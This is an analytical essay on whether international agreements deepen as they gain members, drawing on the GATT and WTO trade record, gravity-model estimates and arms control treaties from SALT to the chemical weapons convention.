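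Chacha and Nussipov attribute the difference in follow-up agreements to learning from the first one. This is some of the better evidence for starting broad and deepening later, since it suggests that a large membership need not prevent a deeper second agreement. But groups that were unhappy with their first agreement probably didn't negotiate another, so the follow-up agreements may come from groups that always had more in common. Trade is also a favourable case for this approach, because members can withhold its benefits from non-members.

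### When the trade-off appears

Some agreements work only if all members do the same thing. Countries that share a currency have a single money supply, so admitting a country that prefers higher inflation could change policy for everyone. European governments discussed letting a core group of countries adopt the common currency first, and required countries to meet conditions on inflation and budget deficits before joining. In other areas, the European Union has sometimes replaced common standards with mutual recognition, under which each member accepts goods that meet another's standards. Gilligan suggests this may have been a way for a larger and more varied membership to avoid the trade-off.

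Where members can take on different commitments, the trade-off depends more on free riding. In the model by Stone and his co-authors, a leader that can cheaply withhold the benefits from outsiders attracts every state and can demand the level of effort it prefers. If exclusion is too expensive, the leader can pay for an institution that detects cheating sooner. Members then gain less by cheating, so the leader can demand more and also keep smaller states in the agreement. Founders who start broad and hope to deepen the agreement therefore have a reason to set up good monitoring early, even while there is little to monitor.

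Adding members is thus most likely to reduce depth when everyone must accept the same terms and the newcomers want much weaker ones, or when states can enjoy the benefits without joining. The sea treaty with two limits avoids the first problem only if the founders can tell which states are really reluctant. If one of the four keen states claims that it can't go below 85 tonnes either, and nobody can check, the other three may insist on the same limit, which would leave all ten states at 85 tonnes.

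## Did the world trade system deepen as it widened?

Twenty-three governments negotiated the GATT in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), has 166 members. Governments repeatedly tried to make the agreement more demanding as they admitted more countries, so trade is the longest test of whether an agreement can do both.

The GATT was a treaty with a small secretariat in Geneva. Each member had a schedule listing the highest tariffs it could charge on particular goods, and members negotiated lower limits in occasional rounds of talks. The WTO took over these rules in 1995 and added others on services, patents and copyright, along with a stronger system for settling disputes. Because each member has its own schedule, the agreement has always allowed the separate commitments that Gilligan recommends. He notes that its founders wanted a wide membership from the start.

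### The negotiating rounds

The tariff figures below are commonly cited averages for industrial countries' duties on manufactured goods.

| Round | Members | Approximate tariff cut | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 26 percent | None |
| Four rounds, 1949 to 1962 | 20, rising to 40 | 3 or 4 percent each | None |
| Kennedy, 1964 to 1967 | About 60 at the start | 37 percent | Duties on goods sold abroad below their normal price |
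| Tokyo, 1973 to 1979 | About 85 at the end | 33 percent | Optional codes on subsidies, product standards and other barriers |
| Uruguay, 1986 to 1994 | About 90, rising to 128 | 38 percent | Services, intellectual property, farm trade, binding dispute rulings |
| Doha, 2001 to 2015 | About 140, rising to 162 | No agreement | Customs procedures |

Tariffs were very high after the war, and the founders made some of the easiest cuts right away to show that the agreement could work. The next four rounds achieved little, while membership doubled. Bearce and colleagues see this slowdown as early evidence that cooperation became shallower as countries joined. But the Kennedy Round then cut tariffs by a larger percentage than the founders had, with more than twice as many members, so the number of members can't explain the pattern on its own.

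A few large traders probably contributed more to the tariff cuts than the growing membership did. The European Community was putting a common tariff around six countries, which gave the United States a strong reason to negotiate, and Congress had authorised the president to cut most American tariffs by up to half. Developing countries made up most of the new members, and the other members did not expect them to match the cuts. The GATT could therefore add many members without requiring much of them.

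The percentages also make the later rounds look deeper than they were, because each cut applies to the tariff left by earlier rounds. A 40 percent tariff that fell by the average amount in every round would have lost about 10 percentage points in 1947 and only 4 in the Uruguay Round, ending near 7 percent. By then, most further deepening had to come from covering new subjects.

Members first tackled many of those subjects in the Tokyo Round. They could not all agree on rules about subsidies or product standards, so the willing ones signed separate codes. According to *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity* (Goldstein and Sykes, 2025), five of these codes later became binding on every WTO member. They cover subsidies, product standards, import licensing, customs valuation and duties on underpriced imports. Two more, on civil aircraft and government purchasing, are still optional.

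### How the rules affected depth

Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a member that lowers a tariff for one trading partner must lower it for all the other members, which can discourage deep cuts. For example, if Brazil buys equal numbers of cars from Japan and South Korea, and lowers its car tariff in exchange for a lower Japanese tariff on beef, South Korea also gets the lower car tariff but gives nothing for it. Brazil therefore has a reason to offer less, or to wait until South Korea also offers something in return. The problem grows as more car exporters join. Negotiators reduced it by bargaining mainly with the largest supplier of each product, which would receive most of the benefit.

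But the same rule makes a concession more valuable to the country that gave something up for it. Once Japan has negotiated a lower Brazilian tariff on cars, Brazil can't offer South Korea an even lower one and leave Japanese carmakers at a disadvantage. Staiger (2018), in *Trade Agreements, Tariff Bargaining, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring*, argues that the rule works well alongside reciprocity, the practice of answering one country's tariff increase with a proportionate increase. A large importer's tariff can make foreign sellers lower their prices, so they bear part of its cost. If the importer's partners respond in proportion, it loses that advantage and has less reason to raise the tariff.

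Consensus slows an agreement down much more directly. The GATT's text allowed majority voting, but members soon began making only decisions that none of them opposed. In the example with 31 states, a two-thirds majority could first deepen the agreement open to all in the sixth year. Under consensus, the 16 percent cut could not rise until the sixteenth year, when even state 31 would want 17 percent. More members also make an objection more likely. In 1983, Thomas Graham contrasted the 88-member GATT with the two dozen mostly like-minded governments that had drafted it.

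Consensus also prevents members from weakening the text, so an agreement's depth on paper should not fall. Bearce and colleagues argue that the GATT's depth in practice could still fall, because members could not agree to ban the barriers that replaced tariffs, and the loser of a dispute could block the ruling. They cite a study by Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt, who found that only two-fifths of rulings in favour of a complaining country led to full compliance, and nearly a third led to none.

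Goldstein and Sykes judge the GATT more favourably. They point out that members adopted about three-quarters of the dispute reports and that average tariffs fell sharply. They argue that the weak rules helped the agreement last, because a government under pressure at home could protect an industry for a while without rejecting the whole system.

### How the Uruguay Round ended

The United States and the European Community wanted the Uruguay Round to bind everyone to the former codes and to rules on services and intellectual property. They insisted on a single undertaking, a package that each member had to accept or reject as a whole. A package can deepen an agreement by combining things that different governments want. A country that dislikes patent rules may accept them if it also gets better market access for its textiles. But a package also lets any member hold up the whole agreement over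 one part.

Many developing countries had little interest in the new rules and, under consensus, could have refused them. The United States and the European Community, the two largest markets, got around this veto by withdrawing from the GATT and joining the WTO, which carried over the old tariff limits but only for its own members. A country that rejected the package would have kept its GATT vote but lost the guarantee of those limits in the two largest markets. Bearce and colleagues call this the "raw use of power", a phrase from the political scientist Richard Steinberg. Even with that power, the negotiations took more than seven years.

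The Uruguay Round is the strongest case in the trade record for starting broad and deepening later. More than a hundred governments accepted obligations that most of them had avoided in the Tokyo Round. According to the transformational view, members accept more as they learn from one another, but many of these governments did so because they would otherwise have lost access to markets. The United States and the European Community had in effect founded a new agreement and set accession terms for the members of the old one. Founders can repeat this only if they can withhold the benefits and a few of them supply most of what the others want.

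### What happened after 1995

WTO members next tried to deepen the rules in the Doha Round, which they opened in 2001, again as a single package, and effectively abandoned in 2015. The United States and Europe could no longer settle a deal between themselves and expect other members to follow, because China had joined and the markets of India and Brazil had grown. If the two powers had left to found another organisation, they would also have put the rules they obtained in 1994 at risk.

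One part of the Doha agenda, the Trade Facilitation Agreement, did survive separately. It simplifies customs procedures and applies to all who ratify it, but lets developing countries set their own timetables for much of it, which is close to what Gilligan would recommend. Members completed their second review of the agreement on 4 December 2026 and adopted 19 recommendations, mostly about carrying it out, according to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026).

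Enforcement has weakened too. A country that loses a WTO dispute can appeal to a seven-seat court, where three judges must hear each case. Members appoint judges by consensus, so the United States was able to block new appointments, and by December 2019 only one judge was left. A losing government can therefore avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the court can't hear the case.

Widening is not to blame for the United States blocking WTO rulings. The United States was a founding member of the GATT and could have blocked rulings just as easily when there were only a few other members. Goldstein and Sykes blame the WTO's rigidity. Its judges ruled against several American trade practices, including temporary tariffs against import surges, and Washington could not change the rules because any change needed consensus. China's rise created further problems that the drafters of the rules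 had not anticipated. Goldstein and Sykes argue that the United States has in effect left the WTO, since it ignores its own tariff limits and the most-favoured-nation rule.

If they are right, a group can deepen an agreement on paper and make it shallower in practice, because members break rules they can't renegotiate. But the United States had done more than any other country to create these rules, and competition from China would have put pressure on any trade agreement. Their account can't show that a looser WTO would have kept American tariffs within the limits.

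### Measuring the effect on trade

The text of a treaty shows what members promised. To estimate how much those promises changed trade, economists use a gravity model, so called because trade, like gravity, increases with the size of the two economies and decreases with the distance between them. If the model predicts from these and other conditions that two GATT members would trade $100 million a year, and they actually trade $120 million, economists attribute the extra 20 percent to membership, provided that nothing else explains it. The average of this effect over all pairs of members is an estimate of the GATT's de facto depth.

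In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose used such a model and found no clear sign that the GATT or the WTO had increased trade, which started a long dispute. Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz replied that he had misclassified many participants as outsiders. Colonies and newly independent countries, for example, often had rights and duties under the GATT without formally belonging to it. If they traded more because of those rights, counting them as outsiders would hide the effect. When the three researchers reclassified these participants, they found a large increase in trade.

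The choice of controls mattered more. Trade between two countries also depends on the alternatives available to each. Australia and New Zealand, for example, trade heavily with each other partly because both are far from everyone else. Economists now usually allow for this by giving each importer and each exporter a separate adjustment for every year. Using a version of the Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz model without these adjustments, Bearce and colleagues estimated that participation raised trade by about 46 percent. With the adjustments, the estimate from the same data was about 7 percent.

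Bearce and colleagues then asked whether the effect depended on the number of members. Their main test uses 681,086 observations, each recording what one country imported from another in one year between 1948 and 2012. Besides the yearly adjustments, they include one for each pair of countries, which absorbs lasting influences such as distance or a common language. In their 2021 draft, the GATT's effect is given approximately by

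effect = 0.33 − 0.06 × ln(number of members)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The effect is also on a logarithmic scale, so 0.18 means about 20 percent more trade.

| Institution | Members | Estimated effect | Extra trade between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1948 | 10 | 0.18 | 20 percent |
| GATT, about 1964 | About 60 | Indistinguishable from zero | Uncertain |
| WTO, 1995 | 98 | 0.39 | 48 percent |
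| WTO, 2005 | About 148 | Indistinguishable from zero | Uncertain |

(They count a country only from the first year in which it belonged for at least six months, which is why the GATT starts with 10 members and not 23.)

The evidence that the GATT stopped working once enough countries had joined is much weaker than it looks in the table, which seems to show this happening to both institutions. An effect that is indistinguishable from zero may still be positive, and at 60 members the formula gives roughly 9 percent more trade. The estimated rate of decline in the effect, −0.06, has a standard error of 0.05, so the data are compatible with a decline more than twice as steep or with none. The estimate is somewhat clearer when Bearce and colleagues use only the GATT years.

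The main test uses the logarithm of imports, which very small trade flows can distort, so it leaves those flows out. A second method, a Poisson estimator, includes them, along with pairs of countries that don't trade at all. It finds no trade-off for the GATT, because it finds no positive effect on trade whether the GATT had few members or many. By contrast, when Bearce and colleagues return to the data from Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz and make fewer adjustments, the GATT's effect starts very high and declines but never disappears. So it is uncertain how much the GATT increased trade and whether the effect shrank.

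The result for the WTO is stronger. The WTO's effect fades in the main test, and under the Poisson estimator it is clearly positive only while the organization has fewer than about 125 members. The decline is steep, but its size is less certain, because the coefficients in the draft imply a starting effect of about 0.67, while Bearce and colleagues report 0.39.

The estimates could also reflect something else that changed over time, because the WTO gained members almost every year. For example, members may have made the most useful reforms first, or found new ways to protect their industries as the old ones became illegal. A later version of the analysis allows for each institution's age, and the decline remains for both institutions, though it becomes smaller for the WTO. Even this can't show that consensus caused the decline, because the number of members doesn't measure whether any of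 them uses its veto. Later entrants generally faced stricter accession terms, which should have made the WTO more effective as it grew. This counts against accession terms as an explanation for the decline.

In the main test, two countries with a smaller, preferential agreement, which gives them better terms than outsiders, trade on average about 50 percent more than they otherwise would. The average increase is about 7 percent for the GATT and 15 percent for the WTO. Governments tend to sign preferential agreements when they already expect trade to grow, which would make the effect of these agreements look larger than it is. Bearce and colleagues suggest that governments turned to smaller agreements because the WTO could not give them the depth they wanted.

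### Which sequence the trade record supports

The GATT's founding supports neither sequence, because the agreement was both broad and deep by the standards of 1948. It gained members and obligations from then until 1994, which on paper is a success for starting broad and deepening later. But the largest traders made most of the early tariff cuts, and the final step depended on a threat to leave other members behind. Estimates for the WTO suggest that this depth did not last in practice as membership grew.

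The five Tokyo codes that became universal support starting deep among a few and then broadening. Willing members wrote the rules first, and the others accepted them about fifteen years later. The European Community's growth also supports this sequence, subject to the doubts already discussed about how much its trade estimates prove. In both cases, newcomers joined to secure access to a market. The WTO's record since 1995 mostly supports neither sequence. Its large membership has not agreed on another general round, and groups that want to go further have had trouble bringing their agreements into the organisation.

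Some economists doubt that the WTO needs to go much further. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) ask whether the move to smaller agreements might be an efficient division of labour, with the WTO handling barriers at the border and smaller groups handling domestic rules. Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger (2026), in *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration*, find that negotiating over tariffs while leaving governments free to set their own domestic standards remains sound even when great powers are rivals. Economists call such an agreement "shallow", but it can require governments to keep tariffs much lower than they otherwise would.

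### Agreements among willing members

Groups of WTO members still write agreements that bind only themselves, which trade officials call plurilateral. The most successful group works on services regulation and agreed in 2021 on clearer procedures for licensing foreign suppliers such as engineers and accountants. Seventy-two economies have committed to the rules, which are in force for 58 members, according to the WTO's *Services domestic regulation disciplines enter into force for Kazakhstan* (2026). Each participant writes the rules into its own schedule of commitments and applies them to suppliers from every WTO member. Outsiders therefore benefit without adopting the rules, but this does little to discourage participants, because a country that simplifies its own licensing gains from it whatever others do.

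A group that wants its own treaty within the WTO needs the consent of every member, including those that don't intend to join. The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement shows how hard that consent is to get. It would make investment rules more transparent and simplify the paperwork, and 131 members support it, 94 of them developing countries. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, 165 of the 166 members backed adding it to the WTO's rules, but India blocked it, according to Geneva Watch (2026).

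The investment facilitation agreement stalled at the WTO even though it is shallow. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal note in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* (St. Martin News Network) that it gives investors no new access to markets and no right to sue governments, and that India has already made similar reforms at home. India objects to the precedent. It argues that agreements of this kind could erode the WTO's founding principles, and it wants general safeguards before members admit any of them. Outsiders have some reason for caution, because countries that declined to sign the Tokyo codes later had to accept most of them.

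Kanth (2026) reports in *Trade* that the conference also ended without agreement on WTO reform or farm trade. The members' long-standing promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed.

The 67 participants in a separate agreement on electronic commerce, about 40 percent of WTO members, have decided not to wait for consensus and have announced interim arrangements to apply it among themselves. They asked the WTO's director-general to hold the ratification documents and wanted the secretariat's support. India and Pakistan questioned whether the group could use WTO institutions without the other members' consent, and the United States and Brazil shared some of their concerns, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Participants are going ahead anyway. Switzerland, for example, began a public consultation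 on the agreement in October that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*).

This digital trade agreement is an attempt to start deep among a few countries and broaden later, though it is too early to know how deep it is or whether others will join. Its participants lack the leverage that the United States and the European Union had in 1994, because countries that stay out keep their existing access to the participants' markets.

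India may be softening its position. In September it proposed principles for the safeguards it wants, shortly after the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes India, called for ways to bring plurilateral agreements into the WTO. Experts quoted in Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) disagree about whether this is a real change. In early December, Mehta's *India's WTO Paradox* (2026) still criticised India's resistance to the investment and electronic commerce agreements. The wider reform talks have produced many proposals but little agreement, and the next ministerial conference is not due until 2028 (Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026)). All members say they want to keep the consensus rule, so India's safeguards will need every member's approval too.

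## In what order did arms control agreements gain depth and members?

The European Community and the largest traders in the GATT could bring in reluctant states by offering access to their markets. Governments negotiating arms treaties seldom have anything as attractive to offer, and a state that stays out can endanger the members. The main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons developed in four different ways.

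| Agreement | First commitment | Members | Verification at the start | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet strategic treaties | Freeze on some missile launchers (1972) | Two | Satellites | Large cuts and on-site inspections from 1987; the last treaty expired in 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No new nuclear powers (1968) | More than 40 in 1970, about 190 now | Inspections of declared nuclear material | Wider inspections from 1997, in states that accept them |
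| Biological Weapons Convention | Total ban (1972) | A few dozen in 1975, 190 now | None | Annual declarations from 1987, but no inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Total ban and destruction of stocks (1993) | 87 in 1997, 193 now | Routine inspections, and others at a member's request | Members finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023 |

### Washington and Moscow

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972 with a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Downs and colleagues point out that neither side gave up much in the freeze. The United States had no such launchers under construction, the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building, and both could add missiles on submarines. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but let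 each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent by 1985. The US Senate never approved it.

These agreements set limits on things that satellites could count, such as missile silos. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, and neither government would let the other's inspectors in to look. That changed in 1987 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched. START followed in 1991 with about a dozen kinds of inspection. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads.

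Better verification makes lower limits possible. Suppose two rivals could each secretly build 50 missiles a year, and neither would feel safe if the other might exceed the limit by more than 10 percent. If satellites took four years to reveal the extra missiles, a cheater could build 200 before the other side reacted, so neither would accept a limit below 2,000. If inspectors could find the missiles within a year, a cheater could build only 50, and both could accept a limit as low as 500.

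A third member can raise the lowest safe limit again. If each government feared that the other two might cheat together, it would have to allow for twice as many hidden missiles, and the limit would double to 1,000 even with inspectors. An agreement may therefore have to become shallower as members join, even if none of them free rides. Leaving the third state out doesn't solve the problem, because it can then build missiles openly.

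### What followed New START

No other established nuclear power ever joined the strategic treaties between Washington and Moscow. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START after the Soviet Union broke up, but only to give up the weapons they had inherited. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them and could ignore China, which had a few hundred at most. That became harder as Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it blamed a Russian missile that broke the range limit, but it also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

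New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while Russia and the United States negotiated a new one, and that Donald Trump turned him down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, gives a similar account from Moscow. By December 2026 no talks on limits had begun in any format.

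The United States therefore gave up a narrow limit in the hope of a broader one and now has neither. The loss was limited because Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and no longer admitted inspectors. By 2026 Washington could have preserved the numerical limits, but restoring verification would have required further negotiation.

China objects to a three-way treaty mainly because its arsenal is smaller. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) also lists this among China's reasons. In 2025 China had about 600 warheads, while the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,300. An equal cut of one-third would leave China with 400 and each of the others with more than 2,400. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, and the United States would face two rivals with 3,100 warheads between them.

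Separate limits, which Gilligan recommends, are harder to agree on for nuclear weapons than in his model of a treaty among five polluters, where the amount a state wants to emit doesn't depend on how much the others emit. The number of warheads a government wants depends heavily on how many its rivals have, so a generous limit for China would make the United States less willing to accept a strict one. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze their forces at present levels. Each would then have its own limit, but China would have to accept permanent inferiority, or at least stop building before the others had cut anything.

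China has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, make deep cuts. It last held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's own statement omitted the usual demand that the others cut first, which could be a concession. But Trump said the same morning that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. Even after such a cut, the United States would have almost three times as many warheads as China had in 2025.

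### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together and opened it to every state in 1968. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they could expect access to civilian nuclear technology.

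The treaty grew very broad on these terms, although France and China joined only in 1992 and India, Pakistan and Israel never have. The depth of the commitment varied by member. Sweden made a deep one because it had seriously considered building a bomb, but most members had no prospect of building one and gave up nothing. The treaty also had excludable benefits, since countries that exported reactors and fuel could refuse to sell to outsiders. In 1992 the main suppliers agreed to sell to a state without nuclear weapons only if it placed all its nuclear material under inspection. They made an exception for India in 2008, which weakened the incentive to join.

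IAEA inspectors at first checked mainly the material a government had declared, so a government could easily hide other nuclear work. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq, a member since 1969, had a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly. They had checked the declared fuel there but had not looked in the other buildings.

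Governments strengthened the system in two steps. The IAEA first adopted measures that its existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, for measures that needed each state's consent. A state that adopts it reports on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors into undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states now have such a protocol in force.

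This is the best case in arms control for starting broad and deepening later, but the change took almost thirty years and followed a war that exposed the problem. The wider inspections are also voluntary. Argentina and Brazil have not signed an Additional Protocol, and Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021. Most states that accept wider inspections weren't planning to build a bomb, so for them the inspections mainly mean paperwork and some inconvenience, while the states with the most to lose can refuse.

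The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons was complete from the start, so the Additional Protocol deepened only verification. The five nuclear powers' duties have hardly deepened. Kimball writes that these powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than fifteen years. Members can also leave. In 1993 North Korea refused an inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced its withdrawal. It suspended that decision but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Downs and colleagues already thought in 1996 that nonproliferation efforts were weakening because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper.

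### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union had long opposed on-site inspections, and the American and British governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they saw little military use for biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced these weapons in 1969, so the ban changed little for the United States.

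The Biological Weapons Convention should have changed a great deal for the Soviet Union, which instead secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty took effect. Although the ban was total, it therefore had almost no depth in practice for the member that mattered most.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began talks in 1995 to strengthen it. The aim, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, was a legally binding protocol. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, allowed visits to some of them, and set up investigations of suspected breaches. More than fifty states regularly took part in the talks.

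On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol on biological weapons. He said that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). In biology, these two objections are compatible. A factory can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon in the same tank, and clean the tank before inspectors arrive. The inspectors might find no sign of a weapon but still learn a good deal about a company's strains and methods, or about a government's defence research.

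The United States also rejected any further negotiation of a protocol (Rissanen, 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*). The talks ended in August without agreement even on a final report (Rissanen, 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*). At a review conference that winter, the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that no other country supported this. The chairman suspended the conference to save it from outright failure, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction.

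Many people blamed the United States for the collapse of the talks. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that they would have reached an impasse anyway, because some other governments had wanted to weaken the convention all along. Nobody can test this, because the United States rejected the protocol before that could happen. But the Obama administration also declined to revive the protocol, which suggests the obstacles went beyond one president's dislike of treaties.

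A new working group, created in 2022, has tried again with a wider agenda. Compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects, which also include scientific advice and help for members under attack. Its August 2025 session ended with a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Delegates were supposed to adopt a final report in December 2025 but could not complete one, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). They debated whether a proposed further group on verification should be able to use the findings of a new scientific body, but reached no conclusion. The chair asked Mexico, Pakistan and Russia to write another version, according to CBW Events. CBW Events also reports that the United States held a side event on a proposal to use AI for verification, many aspects of which were unresolved.

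In August 2026 delegates made progress on the scientific body, including how often it would report, but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that only five days of negotiation were left, from 7 to 11 December, just before the members' annual meeting. A review conference follows in 2027 (NTI). Success would probably bring a scientific body and more talks about verification, but no inspections for some time.

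Membership has meanwhile kept growing, reaching 190 when Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments. Neither accession makes verification more likely, and because decisions require consensus, each adds another government that could block it.

### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention had nearly everything that the biological one lacked. It opened for signature in January 1993, and 130 governments signed within three days. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under supervision. The OPCW, an organisation in The Hague, inspects military sites and civilian factories that handle the relevant chemicals. A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection of any site. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection.

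Several conditions made the Chemical Weapons Convention possible, and most of them did not exist twenty years earlier. Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted on-site inspection in principle in the late 1980s, and both superpowers gained practice in it under the INF Treaty. In 1990 the two countries, which held the largest chemical weapons stocks, agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had, before the global treaty was concluded. Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population had also convinced governments that had doubted the danger of further spread.

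Chemical companies helped too, through trade associations in the United States and elsewhere that advised negotiators on how to inspect factories without exposing trade secrets. Several governments also held trial inspections. Under an arrangement called managed access, a factory can cover equipment or turn off a screen as long as it satisfies the inspectors in some other way. Biotechnology and drug companies were far less willing to accept inspection in the talks on biological weapons.

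Chemical weapons are also easier to detect through inspections than biological weapons. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which requires large plants and storage sites and leaves lasting traces, but a government can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample. The two conventions therefore differ partly because the weapons do, and the chemical convention's inspections would have been much less effective in the biological convention.

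The Chemical Weapons Convention gave outsiders a reason to join by barring members from trading certain chemicals with non-members from 2000. By October 1996 it had the 65 ratifications it needed to take effect, without the United States or Russia, the two countries with the largest stocks. If the United States stayed out, American companies stood to lose exports, and the country would have no seat on the council that was to run the inspections. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect, and Russia joined that November. Unlike the founders in Gilligan's model, the willing states went ahead without the reluctant ones, and they could restrict trade to make staying out unattractive.

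The depth of the Chemical Weapons Convention is easy to overstate. In 1985, before the convention existed, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and much of the Russian stockpile was old and dangerous to keep. Both countries might have destroyed much of their stockpiles without a treaty, although probably more slowly and without inspectors. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. In 1998 Congress also let the president refuse one on national security grounds, which contradicts the convention's text.

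The convention also had a predecessor in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let states keep them and had no means of verification. A defender of starting broad and deepening later could count the 1993 convention as the second stage. But it came 68 years after the protocol, and the end of the Cold War probably did at least as much as the earlier ban to bring it about.

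### Does gradual admission suit security?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had good reason to doubt that their case for gradual admission applied to security. Their case depends on founders being able to wait for reluctant states. A state outside the sea treaty keeps polluting at its usual rate while the founders wait, but a state outside an arms treaty may build up its forces because the members are reducing theirs.

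Governments' positions on arms control also depend on how threatened they feel, and can reverse within a few years. The Ottawa treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, began among willing states and grew to more than 160 members. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia decided to leave: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A member that feels threatened can leave the treaty on six months' notice, so it doesn't have to persuade the others to weaken the rules.

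The strategic treaties support the same doubt, since they deepened for decades without attracting a third nuclear power. But they are only one case, and the two founders were uninterested in admitting anyone for most of that time. We can't tell from the record what would have happened if they had offered China terms in 1990, when its arsenal was small and it had less reason to expect parity.

Groups that control exports are an exception. Seven governments founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, and it now has 48. The Australia Group, which restricts exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has grown from 15 countries to more than 40. In both, existing members decide by consensus whom to admit, and they expect newcomers to have effective controls already. This closely resembles starting deep among a few and then broadening. But the rules are not legally binding, and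 they limit what members sell to others, which is much easier to accept than a limit on their own weapons. Gradual admission is therefore most doubtful for treaties that limit members' own arsenals.

### Do deeper arms treaties need stronger enforcement?

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922, set separate limits for the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever formulated and also the one with the most compliance problems. It had no inspectors. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

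Their most striking figure is for the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. But Japan began building it in November 1937, almost a year after leaving the treaty, so it isn't evidence of a breach. The smaller violations are enough to show that these governments cheated knowingly but fairly modestly while the treaty lasted, and that the more serious failure came when Japan withdrew.

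The treaties of 1987 to 1991 fit their argument less well. The INF Treaty, START and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe all required large cuts, and none set out penalties for cheating. Downs and his co-authors admit they were inclined to count these as deep agreements that need little enforcement, and held back only because the Soviet collapse made the treaties' depth so uncertain.

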